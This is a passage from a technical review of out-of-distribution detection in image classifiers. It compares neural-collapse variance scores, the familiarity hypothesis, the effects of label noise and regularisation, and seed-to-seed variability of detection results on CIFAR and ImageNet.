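MahaVar's extra term uses an image's distances to all the class averages, while Mahalanobis++ uses only the smallest distance. Kim and Yoon sorted each image's distances from smallest to largest. For ID images, the smallest distance was much lower than the rest, which were large and similar. For OOD images, the smallest distance stood out less, so the distances had a lower variance. On both CIFAR datasets, the average variance for ID images was higher than the median variance for every OOD set. The CIFAR-100 classifier therefore does form clusters, and they carry information about which images are familiar.

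Under perfect collapse, an ID image has a squared distance of 0 to its own class average and $K^2$ to each of the other $C-1$ averages. The variance of these numbers is

$$\frac{(C-1)K^4}{C^2}.$$

Kim and Yoon work out when an OOD image must have a lower variance than every ID image. In their setting, all features are centred and have length 1, the class averages have length $R$, and ID images lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of their class average. The variance is lower if the cosine similarity between the OOD image and every class average is below

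$$\frac{R - \epsilon}{\sqrt{C - 1}}$$

in absolute value. With perfect clusters ($R = 1$, $\epsilon = 0$), the limit is 0.33 for 10 classes, 0.10 for 100 and 0.03 for 1,000. With looser clusters, say $R = 0.8$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, it falls to 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01. Loose clusters and a large number of classes both make the guarantee harder to satisfy, so here the theory points in the same direction as the drop from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100.

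This explanation doesn't fit ImageNet, though. The limit is strictest with 1,000 classes, yet the variance term improves AUROC by 1.19 points on the ImageNet ResNet-50, about as much as on CIFAR-100. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection can work well even when the condition isn't met. Variance is also a weak signal by itself, with an average AUROC of only 59.91% on ImageNet.

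A shortage of feature dimensions can't explain the CIFAR-100 results either. Placing $C$ class averages at equal distances from one another takes at least $C-1$ dimensions. The CIFAR-100 classifier has 512 dimensions for 100 classes, about five per class, while the ImageNet ResNet-50 has about two per class. Of the three ImageNet networks that Kim and Yoon tested, only ViT-B, which has 768 dimensions for 1,000 classes, gained noticeably less from the variance term. But the gain was about as small on CIFAR-10, where 512 dimensions are far more than 10 classes need. *NECO* (2023) is another detector based on neural collapse, so the approach doesn't depend on one formula.

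### Missing familiar features

Clustering describes where an image's features lie, while other work examines how many features an image activates and how strongly. According to the familiarity hypothesis, a detector based on the highest logit succeeds mainly because familiar features are missing from an OOD image, not because it detects new ones.

A logit is a weighted sum of features, so an image gets a high logit if it activates many features that count towards the same class. Suppose three features respond to fur, ears and a snout, and all have a weight of 1 for "dog". A photograph of a dog activates them at 3, 3 and 2, for a logit of 8, while a house number activates them at 0, 1 and 0, for a logit of 1. In a poorly trained network, the fur feature might respond to any rough texture and the ear feature to any corner. The dog might then get 2, 2 and 1, for a logit of 5, and the house number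 1, 2 and 1, for a logit of 4. The network still classifies the dog correctly, but the gap the detector uses to tell the two images apart has shrunk from 7 to 1.

Direct evidence supports the first part of this account. In a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, an image from one of those classes activates about ten features above a level of 1, while an image from the other four classes activates about six. Blurring only the object in single-object photographs shows which features respond to the object and which respond to the background. In a network tested this way, the features that respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for almost all the variation in the highest logit among unfamiliar images. Blurring the familiar objects also made them look unfamiliar to the detector, lowering AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, almost to chance.

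An experiment on CIFAR-100 examined whether better features give a stronger signal. Ten randomly chosen classes were the known ones, and ten others served as OOD images. One DenseNet was trained on only the ten known classes, and another was trained on those plus the remaining 80. For both networks, the detection score was the highest logit among the ten known classes. The average AUROC over five random divisions was 75.7% for the first network and 88.6% for the second, and the average feature activation was 0.34 for the first and 0.51 for the second.

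Both networks had the same 500 images for each known class, so a shortage of images in those classes can't explain the first network's weaker result. The first network trained on 5,000 images in total and the second on 45,000. This agrees with Tajwar and colleagues' results on house numbers, which also varied with the total number of training images. Perhaps a network needs many varied images to learn good features, and the number per class matters less. The second network was probably also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't show whether its stronger result came from better features or from fewer classification mistakes.

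Learning 80 more classes also helped the detector. The full CIFAR-100 classifier does worse at detection than the CIFAR-10 one, but for the second DenseNet only the ten original classes counted as ID. More classes can improve the features but still make detection harder if the detector must treat all of them as ID.

The hypothesis has limits. It predicts that the highest logit should work better than distance to a class average, because each logit gives weight to the features that matter for its class. The highest logit did outperform the original Mahalanobis detector, but in Kim and Yoon's tests on CIFAR-100, it reached 80.25% and Mahalanobis++ reached 82.75%. Yang and colleagues' experiment with stored test images also suggests that CIFAR-100 features contain some information that distinguishes digits and house numbers.

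*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) starts from the hypothesis and warns that a detector that relies only on familiar features will keep missing images whose unusual content the pretrained features don't capture. Its method looks for the parts of an image that the known features don't explain, and it misses fewer anomalies as a result. A detector with this weakness would also miss an unknown object next to a dog, since the dog alone would produce a high logit.

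### Which features argue against the predicted class

Kim and colleagues' refinement of SCALE uses a related pattern. They split the highest logit into contributions that raise it, with sum $C_p$, and contributions that lower it, with total size $C_n$. The share that lowers it,

$$A = \frac{C_n}{C_p + C_n},$$

tends to be larger for OOD images on the ImageNet networks they examined. An OOD image can reach a fairly high logit, but more of its features count against the predicted class along the way.

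On networks without negative features, the refinement adds only this share to SCALE. The addition raises average AUROC from 86.21% to 91.62% on CIFAR-10, but only from 90.24% to 90.65% on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. CIFAR-10 features thus contain a useful signal that SCALE does not use, while SCALE already uses most of the useful signal in ImageNet features. On CIFAR-100, where the refined method trails several simpler detectors, neither pattern seems to separate the images well.

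This is indirect evidence of weaker features, because it comes from detection scores. A more direct test would be to run the benchmark's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers on the same images of digits and textures, count the features that each image activates, and compare these counts with the counts for ID images. Until someone makes that comparison, we can only suspect that the CIFAR-100 classifier's features respond less selectively.

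### When confidence falls on every image

Random label errors can weaken the signal because they make the training loss favour a smaller gap between the top logit and the rest. Suppose 9% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, with the errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. A network that learns the overall pattern without memorising individual images should output a probability of 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, which gives a logit gap of $\ln(0.91/0.01) = 4.5$. If 40% of the labels are wrong, the probabilities are 0.60 and about 0.044, and the gap falls to 2.6. With correct labels, training can keep widening the gap.

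Lower confidence doesn't necessarily make a detector worse, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If ID and OOD scores shrink by the same order-preserving rule, AUROC stays the same. Detection gets worse when ID scores fall more than OOD scores. A larger fall in ID scores is plausible with random errors, because the lower targets apply directly to ID images and affect OOD images only indirectly.

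On a ten-class problem, label smoothing at the common strength of 0.1 sets the target for the correct class to 0.91 and each of the others to 0.01. Random errors in 9% of the labels produce the same targets on average. Smoothing improved detection on Tiny ImageNet, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that 9% random errors on CIFAR-10 lowered KNN's best AUROC from 93.63% to 90.14% and ReAct's from 90.91% to 82.16%. The datasets and networks differ, but the comparison suggests that limited confidence isn't the main problem.

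Memorisation is a more likely cause. Smoothing gives every image of a dog the same target, whereas with random errors most dogs are labelled "dog" and a few are labelled something else, such as "ship" or "frog". A network can fit those few only by learning details of individual images, which could also distort the features of similar images. That would explain why KNN also performs worse, even though it does not use the logits, and why almost all detectors did better when training stopped early.

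Heavy regularisation makes a network's logits less distinct even as it makes the network more accurate. Krumpl and colleagues found that in their ResNet-50s, MixUp, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe squeeze the features into a smaller region and leave more of them near zero. The highest logits also fall within a narrower range, and the scores of ID and OOD images overlap more. Adversarial training also narrows the differences between logits but lowers accuracy, so this narrowing can occur whether accuracy rises or falls.

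The compression that helps in the neural collapse results pulls the images of one class together and keeps the classes apart. A recipe that instead squeezes the whole feature space can move OOD images closer to the ID clusters, even if NC1 stays low. Measuring only the spread of ID images would miss this, so a useful test of the "worse signals" explanation also needs to record where the OOD images lie in feature space.

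### From one training run to the next

A network's initial weights and the order of its training images depend on a random seed. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) trained networks that differed only in the seed and compared several detectors on them. The MobileNet networks for CIFAR-100 averaged 74.75% accuracy, and the ResNet networks for CIFAR-10 averaged 92.73%.

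The table shows standard deviations across seeds. The detection scores are AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR is 100% for perfect detection and, with the equal numbers of ID and OOD images used here, about 50% for guessing.

| Standard deviation across seeds (points) | CIFAR-100 classifier | CIFAR-10 classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| MSP, SVHN | 4.42 | 1.41 |
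| Energy, SVHN | 5.08 | 1.53 |
| KNN, SVHN | 6.95 | 13.32 |
| Mahalanobis, SVHN | 7.07 | 6.45 |
| MSP, other CIFAR | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Energy, other CIFAR | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| KNN, other CIFAR | 1.54 | 7.34 |
| Mahalanobis, other CIFAR | 1.96 | 6.30 |

The seed barely affects accuracy but can change detection substantially. KNN's scores on SVHN with the CIFAR-10 classifier span almost 45 points across seeds. The ranking of detectors also depends on the seed. With the CIFAR-100 classifier and SVHN, the energy score ranks anywhere from first to sixth among seven detectors.

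The variation comes from the networks, not from the random choice of test images. When Szyc and colleagues kept the networks fixed and drew new random samples of OOD images, the standard deviation of AUROC was below 0.3 points. Small changes to a network's design can cause similar variation. Three versions of a deep ResNet had accuracies of 94.50%, 93.64% and 92.91% on CIFAR-10. The energy score's AUPR on SVHN was 87.95%, 77.49% and 67.23%, a drop of almost 21 points as accuracy fell by 1.6 points. KNN's AUPR changed by only 5 points and was highest for the middle version.

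The CIFAR-100 classifier has the larger standard deviation in four of the eight detection rows, and the CIFAR-10 classifier has the larger one in the other four, so the table doesn't show that weaker classifiers vary more. On house numbers, MSP and energy vary about three times as much with the CIFAR-100 classifier, which would fit with unstable signals, but KNN varies more with the CIFAR-10 classifier on both OOD sets. The two classifiers also have different architectures, so even a consistent difference wouldn't have shown that accuracy was the cause.

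Other evidence is just as mixed. When Szyc and colleagues changed which images they used for training and testing, the standard deviation of MSP's AUPR on SVHN was 7.70 points for CIFAR-100 and 2.44 for CIFAR-10. In the main benchmark, by contrast, MSP's average far-OOD AUROC varied by about 0.4 points on both datasets, but there were only three training runs, and averaging over four OOD sets hides some of the variation on each one.

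*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) dropped MNIST from its CIFAR-100 tests because of this kind of variation, which suggests that results on digits can be unreliable with a CIFAR-100 classifier. However, its method trains on images altered by adversarial attacks, including extra outlier images, so the same may not be true of classifiers with ordinary training.

Variation between runs matters most when a comparison uses only one network per dataset, as Kim and colleagues' CIFAR comparison does. Their MSP scores on SVHN differ by 11 points between the two classifiers. If AUROC varies as much as AUPR does in the table, the difference between two randomly chosen networks would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, the square root of $4.42^2 + 1.41^2$. The 11-point gap is therefore unlikely to be pure chance, but its size is uncertain.

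Such variation can't by itself explain why average detection is worse on CIFAR-100, because lucky and unlucky runs should roughly cancel out. It could contribute indirectly if each network added its own random errors to the scores of individual images, but then combining several networks should remove much of the noise and improve detection considerably. When Vaze and colleagues combined five networks on Tiny ImageNet, AUROC rose by only 1 point. The five networks therefore seem to share most of their errors, at least on that task.
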